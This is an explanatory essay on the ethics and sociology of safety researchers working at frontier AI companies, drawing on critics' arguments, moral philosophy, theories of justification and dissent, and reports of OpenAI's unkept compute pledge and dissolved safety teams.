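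The best reply to Ellen is that the company will fill the job anyway, with someone less skilled and less worried. The safety-washing will continue, a little less convincingly, and one fewer person will tell colleagues that their work could kill everyone. People in an organization tend to converge on shared beliefs, so it matters who is there to argue. One commenter thought capability researchers would take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried about it.

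Ellen answered that he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join, because the public would then get a more accurate picture. He also pointed out that a company can be full of engineers who think it is raising the risk of extinction but keep working because they see each other doing the same. The two sides are mostly talking about different audiences. A worried employee could make colleagues more careful and also make outsiders too trusting.

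Carlsmith tried to limit the second effect by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic. He says he is much more worried about misaligned AI than he thinks is typical there, and might push harder for regulation. He also admits that he means his choice of employer as a signal, since he would feel less comfortable working for some of Anthropic's competitors. His essay corrects the impression for its readers, but many more people will hear only that someone well known for worrying about AI has joined the company.

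### Who changes whom

When Carlsmith announced his move, Holly Elmore, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, responded with one word, "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*. She had already given her reasons that April in a post, *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025), which tells anyone who joined a frontier company hoping to influence it to wake up and quit. She argues that one recruit cannot change a company of a thousand people that is in a race and has duties to its investors. The company will change the recruit, through money, prestige and the hope of fixing things from inside.

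In 2016, when the companies were small and a few employees might have set the culture, she favoured putting safety people into OpenAI. She thinks that chance ended around the launch of ChatGPT, when the product became extremely valuable, and that OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams over the next two years showed that they were expendable.

A former OpenAI employee agreed about the pressure in a comment on another of her posts, *Holly Elmore's Shortform*. The commenter wrote that the companies have made it uncool to say that racing ahead could well kill everyone, and that money, status and peer pressure affect even people who think they are immune. This is one person's recollection, though the commenter admits to having struggled with the pressure. Experiments on belief change can test the point more rigorously.

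A commenter called Jason, who took no side on whether people should work at the companies, drew two hypotheses from Elmore's post: that people underestimate how much money and prestige affect their judgement, and that they overestimate how much they influence others. Jason suspected that nearly everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, but across a whole group the two must balance. This is a good reason for modesty, but it doesn't support the claim that "you will be corrupted". Some people can still influence others more than they are influenced, and a person can absorb colleagues' views on one subject while changing those colleagues' minds on another.

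Jason suggested that those who join anyway live well below their salary and publicly commit to yellow lines, at which they would seriously consider leaving, and red lines, at which they would leave. This is stricter than anything Carlsmith or Carlini promised, because outsiders could see when an employee had crossed a line.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, thought Elmore's advice was overstated and probably harmful. He said the idea that corruption is inevitable didn't match his impression of people at the companies. Elmore acknowledged that she hadn't set out all her evidence, but she was more concerned that the companies keep even outsiders quiet. Some have signed confidentiality agreements, and others hope to be hired one day or don't want to fall out with friends on the staff.

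Cotton-Barratt agreed that this could happen, but thought it was a bigger problem for people seeking jobs in AI policy. He said it was a reason for some people to keep their distance, but not everyone. He also thought a job at a frontier company could give people a better platform. A recent Google DeepMind paper on safety and security, for example, had more effect on public debate than the same paper would have had from an unknown group. Elmore was unimpressed, because she doesn't expect the science to arrive in time. She wants the public to see that it is wrong to train ever larger models before anyone knows they will be safe. Cotton-Barratt doubted that the public would reach that consensus unless scientists led the way or there was some great shock.

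Elmore's strategy has drawbacks too. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she announced that she was giving up on the people she had been trying to persuade and would focus on the wider public. One of those people replied that they had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her posts.

### The duty to end the race

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, is less certain than Rogero or Elmore that joining the race is always wrong. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*" that seem to make building it necessary.

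Soares accuses Anthropic's leaders of neglecting this duty. In September 2026 the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he really believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to an employee who had just resigned, and claimed the resignation was not mainly about Anthropic. The former employee rejected that claim almost immediately. Governments are unlikely to stop a race unless the public understands why they should, so a plain answer would have been an easy way to help.

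Anthropic can point to efforts that required bigger sacrifices. Zarkesh, who doubts that the company does more good than harm, credits it with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next big training run, and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety. Amodei has also called publicly for a slower pace. But Anthropic dropped a promise to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, and Zarkesh thinks its hawkish attitude to China and to its competitors has made cooperation harder.

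Hardly any organization does everything it can about any problem, so failing to meet Soares's standard proves little. Some of Anthropic's choices seem to have made the race harder to end, which is a more damaging criticism. Mowshowitz concedes that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

Soares writes about leaders, but his argument also applies to employees in proportion to their power. A researcher can't negotiate with rival companies, but can sign a public statement or argue for restraint in meetings. Carlsmith supports restraint and hopes to do his part, though he says it isn't the current focus of his work. He doesn't consider it his duty to speak out every time Anthropic does something he disagrees with. Someone who accepted Soares's view would probably ask more of Carlsmith.

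### George and the weapons laboratory

So far the critics have mostly argued about results. In a 1973 critique of utilitarianism, Bernard Williams used the story of George to raise the possibility that a job is wrong for someone even if taking it leads to the best result. George, who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job researching them or leave it to a keener rival. He has poor health and small children, and his wife's work to support them strains the family.

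A utilitarian would easily conclude that George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive later. Williams objected to how easy this was. Under utilitarianism, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves, so if George turns the job down, he is responsible for what his more zealous rival does in it. His opposition to these weapons becomes one more preference to weigh against everyone else's. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and the convictions that shape their life. If George must drop his deepest commitment whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best outcome, his actions no longer come from his own convictions.

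A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can reply that George's distress counts, but less than the lives of those the weapons might kill. To a victim, a chemist who stayed away to keep his conscience clear while a keener man did the work has been rather self-indulgent. A subtler reply is that people with firm commitments often do more good over a lifetime than people who recalculate before every choice, so a consequentialist can have good reason to admire George's refusal. William MacAskill answers that George may be mistaken about what his commitment requires, but Williams's point still applies to anyone who really is committed to taking no part.

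Unlike a safety researcher, George would be doing the weapons research itself, and the only good he could do at work would be to do it slowly. He is more like a worried engineer who takes a capability job to keep an enthusiast out. A safety researcher is more like a chemist who joins the laboratory to develop an antidote. Someone committed to protecting people from chemical weapons could do that with a clear conscience, unless the antidote made an army more willing to use the gas because its own soldiers would be safe. Rogero makes essentially this complaint when he says that safety work enables further scaling.

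Unlike real applicants, George also knows exactly who will replace him. 80,000 Hours thinks the companies' high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent, so refusing a job may mean less work gets done. It adds that if you believe the work is harmful overall, there is "a strong common-sense moral case" for not doing it yourself, even if someone else would. This is close to Williams's conclusion, even though the charity usually reasons about results.

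In a companion story by Williams, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and all twenty will die if he refuses. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, and never claimed that integrity must always take priority. If a researcher had good reason to believe that taking a job would noticeably lower the chance of human extinction, Williams's argument would give them a reason to hesitate but might not justify refusing.

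### When everyone makes the same choice

Each researcher may be right that their own work reduces risk, even if the safety team as a whole increases it. Imagine a company with 100 safety researchers, each of whom reduces the risk by one point. Having a respected safety team also helps the company recruit, raise money and fend off regulation, which adds 150 points of risk. If one researcher resigns, the company keeps its reputation and the risk rises by one point, so each researcher does more good by staying. If all of them resign, the risk falls by 50 points, because the company loses the advantages that added 150 points as well as the work that removed 100.

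If the good reputation adds only 50 points, they should all stay. But each researcher's own calculation gives the same result in both cases, because a single resignation hardly affects the company's reputation. A researcher could work out their own net effect perfectly and still not know whether the whole team should be there.

Ellen makes a similar point about replaceability. When someone asked why it would be worse for a worried person to take a job than for anyone else to take it, he answered that treating this only as an individual decision was too limiting, since a protest also works better when many people turn up. He wanted 80,000 Hours and similar organizations to stop recommending the companies, so that a whole community would withdraw its approval together. A few resignations might do more harm than good. In the example, if 20 researchers left and the company's reputation survived,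 the world would lose 20 points of safety work and gain nothing.

The critics disagree about what a mass departure would do. Jason asked Elmore what would happen if everyone from effective altruism, a movement many safety researchers belong to, left the frontier companies together. She expected almost nothing to change at the companies, and thought the benefit would come from a safety movement free to speak clearly. If she is right, the companies don't depend much on the good name that Ellen wants to take away.

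Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, says too many people in the industry don't believe in the risks or don't want to slow down. He thinks these competitors would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal because it would improve their chance of winning and make recruiting easier. This is a serious objection to one company quitting alone, but it has less force against the collective refusal Ellen proposes, which would cover every frontier company.

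Ellen suspected that staff at all three leading companies justified moving faster by arguing that their own company should lead. At most one group can be right, so if each company employed the same number of people who relied on this argument, at least two-thirds of those employees would be helping the wrong company.

The three claims aren't equally weak. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 considers the company's strategy deeply flawed, but still says that its models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's and that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. So the case for Anthropic doesn't depend entirely on its staff's loyalty. CA23 thinks Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. Even if Anthropic is the best company to lead, that only helps if the lead is long enough for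 this research, and CA23 expects it to be less than a month.

Employees could make a more modest claim. One person at OpenAI wrote that they were happy Anthropic existed and that they wanted their own company to succeed without becoming a monopoly. Staff at every company could believe this without contradicting one another, but it gives none of them much reason to speed up.

Zarkesh thinks the belief that Anthropic should lead also affects how people there see everyone else. Much of the company's justification for pushing ahead is that it doesn't trust others to lead, and that justification weakens as its competitors look more trustworthy. As other companies came to share Anthropic's concerns, Zarkesh found it harder to dismiss the thought that work done with pride had made the world worse.

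This had practical consequences by late November 2026, because the companies were discussing how to slow down together. OpenAI had just published figures on how well its underlying models predict text, as a possible basis for a shared limit. Companies normally guard these figures closely, and Zarkesh called the disclosure "a true olive branch", but noted that the measure is crude and might suit OpenAI commercially. Almost any limit will face reasonable objections, and Zarkesh fears that Anthropic may be unable to tell which of its own objections are motivated by a wish to stay ahead.

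## How sociologists explain justifications for questioned work

Sociologists who study how people explain their conduct start by asking who wanted an explanation, which answers satisfy that audience, and what those answers then allow people to do. Supporters and critics of the inside-influence argument, by contrast, want to know whether it is true.

### Motives as answers

The American sociologist C. Wright Mills set out this approach in a 1940 paper, *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive*. Mills treated motives as words that people use when somebody questions what they are doing, whereas most people think of a motive as a force inside someone that causes an act. People ask for a motive when conduct surprises them or when there was an obvious alternative, so nobody asks a commuter why he boards his usual train. A good motive ends the questioning. Each group has a stock of reasons that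 its members accept, which Mills called a vocabulary of motives.

In one of Mills's examples, a medieval monk writes that he fed a poor woman for the glory of God and the salvation of his soul, and a modern reader suspects that he desired her. Mills thought the suspicion came from the reader's own vocabulary, in which sex is a familiar motive. Someone who claims to have joined an AI company to prevent human extinction can expect similar suspicion, because most people take jobs for money or interest and assume the researcher did too. Among people who worry about AI, preventing extinction is an ordinary reason for choosing a job, and a researcher who admitted to coming for the salary would have more to explain.

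Mills thought the justifications people give can affect what they do. Before acting, people often ask themselves what they could say about it afterwards, and they may drop the idea if they have no good answer. He described a businessman who joins the Rotary Club and takes up its language of public service. If the man could not carry on his business without that language, Mills argued, the language is an important factor in what he does, even if he also wants the profit. A researcher might likewise love the technical work and the pay, but be unable to accept the job without an argument that it does some good.

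The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society includes the standard complaint that sociologists who followed Mills studied talk about motives and neglected the motives themselves. Their methods can show how the inside-influence argument works in a conversation, but not how much it mattered, compared with the salary, in anyone's decision to work at an AI company.

### Why the answer is a justification

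In *Accounts*, Scott and Lyman (1968) define an account as a statement that explains questionable behaviour and bridges the gap between what someone did and what others expected. For a safety researcher, the gap is between their beliefs about AI and their job at a company building it. An engineer who thinks AI is harmless can join OpenAI without explaining anything to friends who agree, but someone who has said in public that AI might kill everyone will be questioned by campaigners like Holly Elmore, journalists, and other safety researchers.

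Scott and Lyman divided accounts into excuses and justifications. People who make an excuse admit that the act was bad but deny full responsibility for it, while people who offer a justification accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad. "I only look after the servers, and management decides what to build" is an excuse. Excuses like this are easy to believe at AI companies. Hagendorff (2020) points out in *AI virtues* that the technology is so complex that responsibility spreads across many people, who can come to feel detached from their moral obligations.

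A safety researcher cannot consistently use the excuse of having little power alongside the inside-influence argument. The argument depends on one person making a difference, so the researcher has to accept responsibility for taking the job and claim that it was right. This justification is harder to defend than the excuse because it requires the researcher to have some power and use it well. A researcher may still be tempted to switch, claiming influence when explaining why they joined, then saying after a reckless release that nobody listened to them. If nobody did listen, that is evidence against their justification for joining.

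Joe Carlsmith's essay on joining Anthropic is mostly a justification, but a narrow one, because it defends his job and not the industry. Other people who defend contested practices concede less. *Public accounts*, an analysis of letters to newspapers defending sports teams' use of Native American symbols, found mainly justifications. The letter writers denied anyone was hurt, claimed the practice did good, appealed to authority, or rejected the challenge outright.

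### Breaking a rule one believes in

Eleven years before Scott and Lyman's work, *Techniques of Neutralization* (Sykes and Matza, 1957) tried to explain why teenagers commit crimes. Many delinquents felt guilty, admired honest people, and had rules about whom they could rob, so they seemed to believe in the norms they were breaking. Sykes and Matza therefore doubted a leading theory that delinquents belonged to a subculture whose values were the reverse of respectable ones.

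Sykes and Matza started from the fact that most norms have exceptions. Killing is wrong, but a soldier may kill an enemy in combat, and the criminal law accepts defences such as necessity and self-defence. They argued that delinquents stretch these exceptions further than a court would, which lets them break a rule without rejecting it or thinking much worse of themselves. Sykes and Matza described five ways of doing this, and most have a recognizable counterpart in arguments about AI companies.

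| Technique | Delinquent's version | Possible version at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "I didn't mean it." | "Competition forces us all to hurry." |
| Denial of injury | "I didn't really hurt anybody." | "Somebody else would have done the same work." |
| Denial of the victim | "They had it coming to them." | No close counterpart |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "Everybody's picking on me." | "The critics have no plan of their own." |
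| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I didn't do it for myself." | "I'm here to protect humanity." |

Sykes and Matza thought that people sometimes excuse harm by claiming the victim deserved it, and that they find it easier to forget a victim who is absent, unknown or abstract. Nobody at an AI company argues that humanity deserves to die out, but the victims of a future catastrophe are hard to picture as particular people.

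Other researchers have applied the theory to white-collar crime. *Catching neutralizations*, for example, looks for these techniques in offenders' statements. In a 1974 book, the criminologist Carl Klockars described a dealer in stolen goods who argued that somebody else would buy the goods if he didn't, and that the good he had done in his life outweighed the bad. A safety researcher would recognize both arguments. Calling an argument a neutralization describes what it does for the person who uses it, but does not show that the argument is false.

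The theory fits AI safety imperfectly, because people can only neutralize a norm they accept. Carlsmith accepts that no private company should impose such a risk on everyone, but he doesn't accept that working for one is always wrong. There is no settled rule about that, so researchers who explain why they work at a lab are partly arguing about what the rule should be. *The Continuing Significance of Vocabularies of Motive for Symbolic Interactionist Thought* (2024) identifies accounts given under cultural ambiguity as a recent subject of research, which may be a closer match.

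The appeal to higher loyalties also fits safety researchers awkwardly. Sykes and Matza had in mind delinquents who put a friend or a gang ahead of society, whereas a researcher who hopes to protect humanity is putting the largest possible group first. A researcher who kept quiet about a danger because speaking up would hurt the team would be closer to the delinquent. Someone who joined for humanity's sake and now mostly talks about not letting colleagues down has changed their justification, perhaps without noticing.

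### Who accepts the answer, and who supplies it

The same justification has to satisfy several audiences, and some are easier to satisfy than others. Other safety researchers know the arguments about acceleration and replaceability and will test every step. Carlsmith's essay, written largely for such readers, got a mixed reception. A relative who hears "I'm helping to make it safe" may not ask how the job contributes to the race, particularly if the employer is famous and pays well. Possible recruits are looking for a good reason to join, so they may welcome the justification, and the example of a thoughtful person who joined will reassure them.

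Mills held that a motive has to satisfy the person acting as well as other people. Researchers must convince themselves, and they spend most of their day with colleagues who rely on the same argument, so a justification can go unexamined for years.

People don't have to invent their own accounts. *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017) shows that others often provide them, sometimes even the accuser. In one case, a game warden in Virginia met a hunter dragging a deer without the legally required tag. The warden told him, in a friendly way, that he had to remember to tag his deer first thing. By saying "remember," the warden offered forgetfulness as an explanation. The hunter accepted it and added that he had been hurrying to get the meat out of the heat and hadn't thought about the tag. The warden let him keep the deer but gave him a citation.

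Career advice can give people an account of their work before anyone has accused them of anything. A student who fears AI but would love to work at a famous lab can read on the 80,000 Hours website which lab jobs might reduce the risk and why. The companies supply reasons too, such as Dario Amodei's "Race to the Top". This is normal. In *Organizational accounts*, Smith and Asher quote Scott and Lyman's observation that organizations "systematically provide accounts" for their members.

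A borrowed reason may well be better than one the student would have made up. But 80,000 Hours attaches conditions to its advice, and someone who leaves them out is repeating only the part that answers critics.

Critics also give accounts of other people's conduct. When Elmore replied "Sellout" to Carlsmith's announcement, she attributed to him a motive he had not claimed. Poulson and colleagues would call this a hostile account, one that leaves the accused little to do except admit the offence. It also discourages people from checking the reasons he gave. People who stay out of the companies have their own vocabulary for explaining refusal as a matter of conscience, which someone who had failed an interview could also use.

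### What the employer gains

A justification that many people accept lets a company hire researchers who would otherwise refuse on moral grounds. It can also help keep them there, because an employee who dislikes a decision can conclude that the company needs more people who share that view. And the company gains employees who can answer critics sincerely and in the critics' own terms.

Ben Green, introducing the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), describes a broader pattern that he and others call ethics-washing, in which technology companies use the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation without committing to change their behavior. Hagendorff mentions critics who compare such efforts to the tobacco industry's attempts to clean up the image of smoking. Green's survey of the industry's ethics projects includes the 2015 founding of OpenAI, which began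 as a research organization meant to reduce the threat from AI and is now one of the companies that safety researchers have to justify joining.

Green was writing mainly about published principles, advisory boards and ethics teams. What staff in such jobs manage to change is a separate empirical question. A company could enjoy the same benefits from a safety team that made its models much safer. Nobody has to be cynical either, and a manager who sincerely believes the inside-influence argument will probably recruit more people with it than one who doesn't.

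### Before the job or after it

Sykes and Matza argued that a rationalization can also come before an act and make it possible, though people usually assume it comes afterward, to protect someone from blame. If the inside-influence argument works this way and allows worried people to join AI companies, a convincing refutation would stop some of them. But if they join for the pay or the work and find the argument later, they would just look for another one if it were refuted.

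It is hard to establish whether the justification comes before the offence, because researchers generally meet offenders afterwards. The criminologist Donald Cressey, whose work Sykes and Matza cite, interviewed imprisoned embezzlers and concluded that before taking the money, they had told themselves they were only borrowing it. But a prisoner who remembers it that way may have come up with the justification later. Some critics of the theory doubt that anyone can neutralize something they haven't yet done. They think neutralization better explains why people continue or stop offending than why they begin.

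That objection goes too far, since people can consider how they will explain an action before they take it, as Mills said they do. But *Anticipatory Accounts* (Murphy, 2004) reports that almost all of the work that followed Mills dealt with explanations people gave afterwards.

One remedy is to study acceptance of these arguments at more than one point in time, as *Exploring the Temporal Dynamics of the Neutralization/Delinquency Relationship* (Morris and Copes, 2012) did for delinquency. In a job, though, the same argument can follow one decision and precede the next. A researcher applies, accepts, stays on after a release they opposed, and stays again until their shares vest. A reason they found only after accepting the offer is available when they decide whether to stay. Those who joined mainly for the pay might then remain because of an argument they had never needed before.

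A study of AI researchers could test whether the "influence from inside" argument enables people to join these companies or mostly comes afterwards. It could ask applicants for their views before they hear whether they have an offer, then follow those who join, those who decline and those the company rejects. If the argument enables people to join, applicants who already believe it should be more likely than others to accept similar offers at similar pay. If it mostly comes afterwards, belief should rise among those who join and fall among those the company rejects. A rise would not be conclusive, because new employees also learn things that outsiders don't know, so it would help to ask what changed their minds. Evidence about how the company makes decisions would be a better reason than a general point about the race that they could have assessed before they applied.

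Someone choosing a job can run a smaller version of this test. Before applying, they could write down whether they expect to do better research, steer decisions, raise an alarm or help a careful company stay ahead. They could add what they would expect to see after a year if they were right and what they would do if no lab offered them a job, then give a copy to a friend with no connection to the company. If they joined to steer decisions and a year later defend the job by pointing to their publications, the new reason may be good, but it isn't why they joined. They could also ask whether they would have found the new reason without a need to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's conduct.

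Carlsmith's essay partly serves this purpose. In it he committed himself to reasons that readers can compare with what he says later, but he published it after making up his mind, so it can't show what persuaded him.

### Leaving, objecting and staying loyal

An employee who objects to what the company does after taking the job faces a different choice. The economist Albert Hirschman described the options in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes brands or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to change the organization, through anything from a private complaint to a public protest. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and more willing to object. A loyal member may still threaten to resign, and managers have more reason to listen if they think the member might leave.

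Exit can also weaken voice. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would have complained most effectively. Managers may even welcome their departure. Hirschman observed that officials running a poor public school can face fewer complaints once the most demanding parents move their children to private schools. A safety team may likewise become easier to manage after its most critical members resign.

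Hirschman saw that some organizations are impossible to leave completely. Parents who take their child out of a bad public school, for example, still have to live among the people it educates. Researchers who resign from an AI company are in an extreme version of this position, because if its models cause a global catastrophe, they will suffer along with everyone else. They therefore have a selfish reason, as well as a moral one, to care whether the company gets worse without them.

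Hirschman argued that as an organization becomes more dangerous, its worried members grow more convinced that they must stay to prevent the worst, so leaving becomes harder the longer they put it off. He thought this reasoning was usually an after-the-fact justification for opportunism. But he made an exception for organizations that can do harm on the largest scale, such as the governments of the great powers. The more dangerous their course, he argued, the more useful it is that some of the wiser officials have been spineless enough to stay, because they will still have influence inside when the crisis comes.

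This is one of the strongest cases for staying, and it closely resembles Buck Shlegeris's later idea of ten worried people at a careless AI company. But it is a poor guide to when to leave. Someone who reasons this way could stay whatever the company does, taking good behavior as a sign that their influence is working and bad behavior as a sign that they are needed more than ever.

Hirschman thought that staying quiet is useful only if the person speaks up at the decisive moment. So an official who has kept quiet for years can't yet claim Hirschman's approval, because it depends on whether they speak up when that moment comes. He also thought that governments were more likely to have too much spinelessness than too little.

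People can also exit without voicing their objections. Public Books' *Listen Closely* reports that General James Mattis resigned as Donald Trump's defense secretary in late 2018 after serious disagreements, but did not publicly criticize Trump until June 2020. Anyone who took his resignation as a warning had to guess what it meant. An AI company employee who has signed a non-disparagement agreement may have to leave just as quietly.

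### The effectiveness trap

The Vietnam War did much to shape Hirschman's doubts about quiet insiders. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he asked why the many officials who had doubts about the war did so little to stop it.

Part of his answer was what he called the "effectiveness" trap. An official's effectiveness was the mixture of training, style and connections that made others listen, and the most damaging rumor colleagues could spread about an official was that he was losing his effectiveness. Officials therefore gave way on the current issue to stay effective on later ones, and even senior men with wealth and secure reputations kept quiet. The same thinking stopped them from resigning, since anyone who left would lose even a marginal chance of preventing something bad.

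Waiting to object can be rational. Suppose an employee can make one forceful objection before managers stop listening. Decisions come up one at a time, and objecting to any of them is equally likely to do anything from 0 to 100 points of good. If only one more decision is coming, the employee should object now if that would do more than 50 points of good, the average they can expect from waiting. If ten more are coming, the threshold rises to about 86.

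An employee who always believes there are ten more decisions ahead will keep waiting for one that rates at least 86 in importance. Over eleven decisions, they have about a one-in-five chance of never objecting, whereas someone who lowered their threshold as time ran out would always use the objection. People at AI companies don't know how many decisions remain, and they expect each new model to be more powerful than the last, which makes the next decision look more important than the current one.

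Officials who did speak up faced another problem, which Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and asked him from time to time to make his case. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and his colleagues feel that they had given the other side a fair hearing, while the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits that he enjoyed being his employer's "favorite dove". Hirschman added that once everyone knows what a dissenter will say, they can discount it in advance.

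A safety researcher whom managers invite to every launch meeting and listen to politely may be influencing launches, or may be in Ball's position. It would be more informative to know whether any launch has changed because of something the researcher said.

Doubters were also good at public relations, because they shared some of the critics' doubts. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954 and had serious doubts, spent three-quarters of his time drafting replies to important critics and meeting delegations of outraged Quakers, clergymen and academics. The doubters' orders were to keep such people away from the busy policymakers, who mostly had no doubts. Thomson himself had to prepare the White House pamphlet *Why Vietnam*. He fought to put a question mark after the title, and lost. Remmelt Ellen's complaint about safety-washing is similar, and Thomson's example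 shows that the doubters can be sincere.

Thomson also describes how insiders can contribute to what they oppose. In late 1964 and early 1965, some officials who wanted peace and opposed bombing North Vietnam proposed sending ground troops instead, as a bargaining chip. Others who dreaded a land war recommended bombing. By late 1965, the United States had both a bombing campaign and a ground war, with no prospect of negotiations. An insider who wants to be heard often has to suggest an alternative that the organization might accept. A safety researcher who supports a risky release in return for promised safeguards could get the release without the safeguards.

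Thomson was explaining a disaster from memory, so he looked for reasons dissent had failed. If quiet objections had kept the country out of some other war, there would have been no disaster to explain. He concedes that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. AI researchers can also leave more easily than Thomson's colleagues could. He thought American officials were especially reluctant to resign because, unlike ministers in a parliamentary system, they had no seat in the legislature to return to. A safety researcher can often move to another lab or a nonprofit, though not always with the same access. The trap is also a risk only for those who joined to steer decisions or raise an alarm, not for those who came for the research.

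Thomson ends with a story about Henry Stimson, a former secretary of war. Asked how to bring peace to the world, Stimson is said to have recommended bringing a few able men to Washington who believed peace was possible, working them until they no longer believed it, then throwing them out and bringing in more. A fixed term would also weaken the effectiveness trap, because a person who will leave next year has fewer future occasions to save their influence for. Nicholas Carlini's one-year commitment to Anthropic has some of this advantage, provided he doesn't keep renewing it.

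### Tempered radicals

Thomson's dissenters either kept quiet or became harmless. Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, thought people could object from inside for years without doing either. Their tempered radicals, such as a feminist executive in a traditional company, are committed both to their organization and to a cause that may conflict with its culture. Meyerson and Scully advise them to preserve their ambivalence instead of resolving it by leaving or fitting in.

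Tempered radicals can pursue small wins, which are changes modest enough to achieve without a confrontation. These wins can show what is possible and lead to others. Tempered radicals also learn to speak the organization's language without giving up their own, and keep close ties with people outside who share their cause. Carlsmith fits the description of a tempered radical well, since he is a committed employee with serious objections to what his company is doing. Shlegeris's ten insiders would rely on small wins.

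Meyerson and Scully drew on interviews, conversations, archival reports and their own experience, which are good evidence of how such people cope but not of how often they succeed. Small wins suit some aims better than others. Fairer hiring in one department benefits the people hired, and a safeguard that stops some misuse does good, whatever happens elsewhere. But if the danger is one release that ends in catastrophe, ten years of modest improvements may be worth little unless somebody can also stop that release.

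The position is uncomfortable too. Glessmer (2025), applying Meyerson and Scully's paper to her own work, regretted not calling out things she wanted to, partly because speaking up would show others that they weren't alone. Whatever she decided, she felt she was letting somebody down. She disliked the paper at first, but came to value it because it helped her recognize others working for change from inside and be more patient with compromises that frustrated her. Outsiders may find such patience difficult, because a quiet reformer can look exactly like someone who has given up. Small wins are a partial check, since a reformer who has been at a company for several years should be able to name a few.

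## How much safety staff change what companies do

In July 2023, OpenAI's safety researchers seemed to have won a large concession. The company announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Chips were scarce, so keeping the promise would have left less computing power for training new models and serving customers.

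*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the safety team who said that OpenAI never kept that promise. They said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total use never came close to a fifth. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* (daily.dev) summarizes a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1–2%. In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and was folding it into its other research.

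The wording of the pledge left some room for argument. Read literally, it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, though many people took it to mean a fifth of everything the company would run from then on. Spread evenly, the literal pledge comes to 5% of the July 2023 total each year. If OpenAI's computing power had since grown two and a half times, that amount would be only 2% of the new total, so the 1–2% figure doesn't prove a breach by itself. The refused requests are harder to defend, because the team wanted the chips then, and OpenAI disbanded it before any larger share could arrive.

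Kahn's sources may well have sympathized with the team, but when US senators later asked OpenAI whether it meant to honor the pledge, the company could have answered with a single figure. The evidence so far suggests that the researchers got OpenAI to make a public promise but lacked the influence to get the chips it had pledged.

### Dissolved teams

OpenAI has closed at least two more groups since then. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that outperforms people. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people who promoted the company's stated mission of benefiting humanity.

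A company can close a safety team and keep its work going. Members of the closed teams moved to other teams, and there is a reasonable case for putting safety researchers beside the people who train the models. But a separate team has a head who can ask for resources and protest when managers refuse. Researchers spread across departments may do the same research but have much less say over what happens to it.

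*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), an older interview study, gives some idea of how reorganizations affect people in such jobs. The lead author interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role and gave an outside view of ethics work. The researchers approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined, often because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. They also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars.

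The ethics staff mostly found their colleagues friendly, but they struggled with what sociologists call "decoupling," a gap between an organization's official policy and what it does or achieves. Ali and colleagues traced this gap to three features of the companies.

The managers who launched products held the power, and ethics staff often heard about a product only after engineers had trained the model. One former ethics worker said no vice president would stand up for the team if it got in the way of a launch. A director who worked on another part of the process said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that problems rarely surfaced in his part. Academics had repeatedly criticized that company's algorithms for racial bias.

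Companies also rewarded staff for hitting numerical targets, and ethics is hard to measure. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that leaving harmful activity alone would hurt the company more than slowing that activity down. He never saw evidence that strong during his internship.

Reorganizations were another obstacle. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff had no authority to order changes, so they depended on knowing whom to ask, and each reorganization could undo months of getting to know people.

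Staff who raised concerns sometimes succeeded. One found out which engineer a team listened to and made sure that engineer attended the meeting. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help build a better product. Early consultations went better than late ones. But whether a company dealt with a problem could depend on who happened to be on the team, and the person who raised it took most of the risk. One man quit a job in which he expected that, if something went wrong after a launch, he would have to blow the whistle without any protection.

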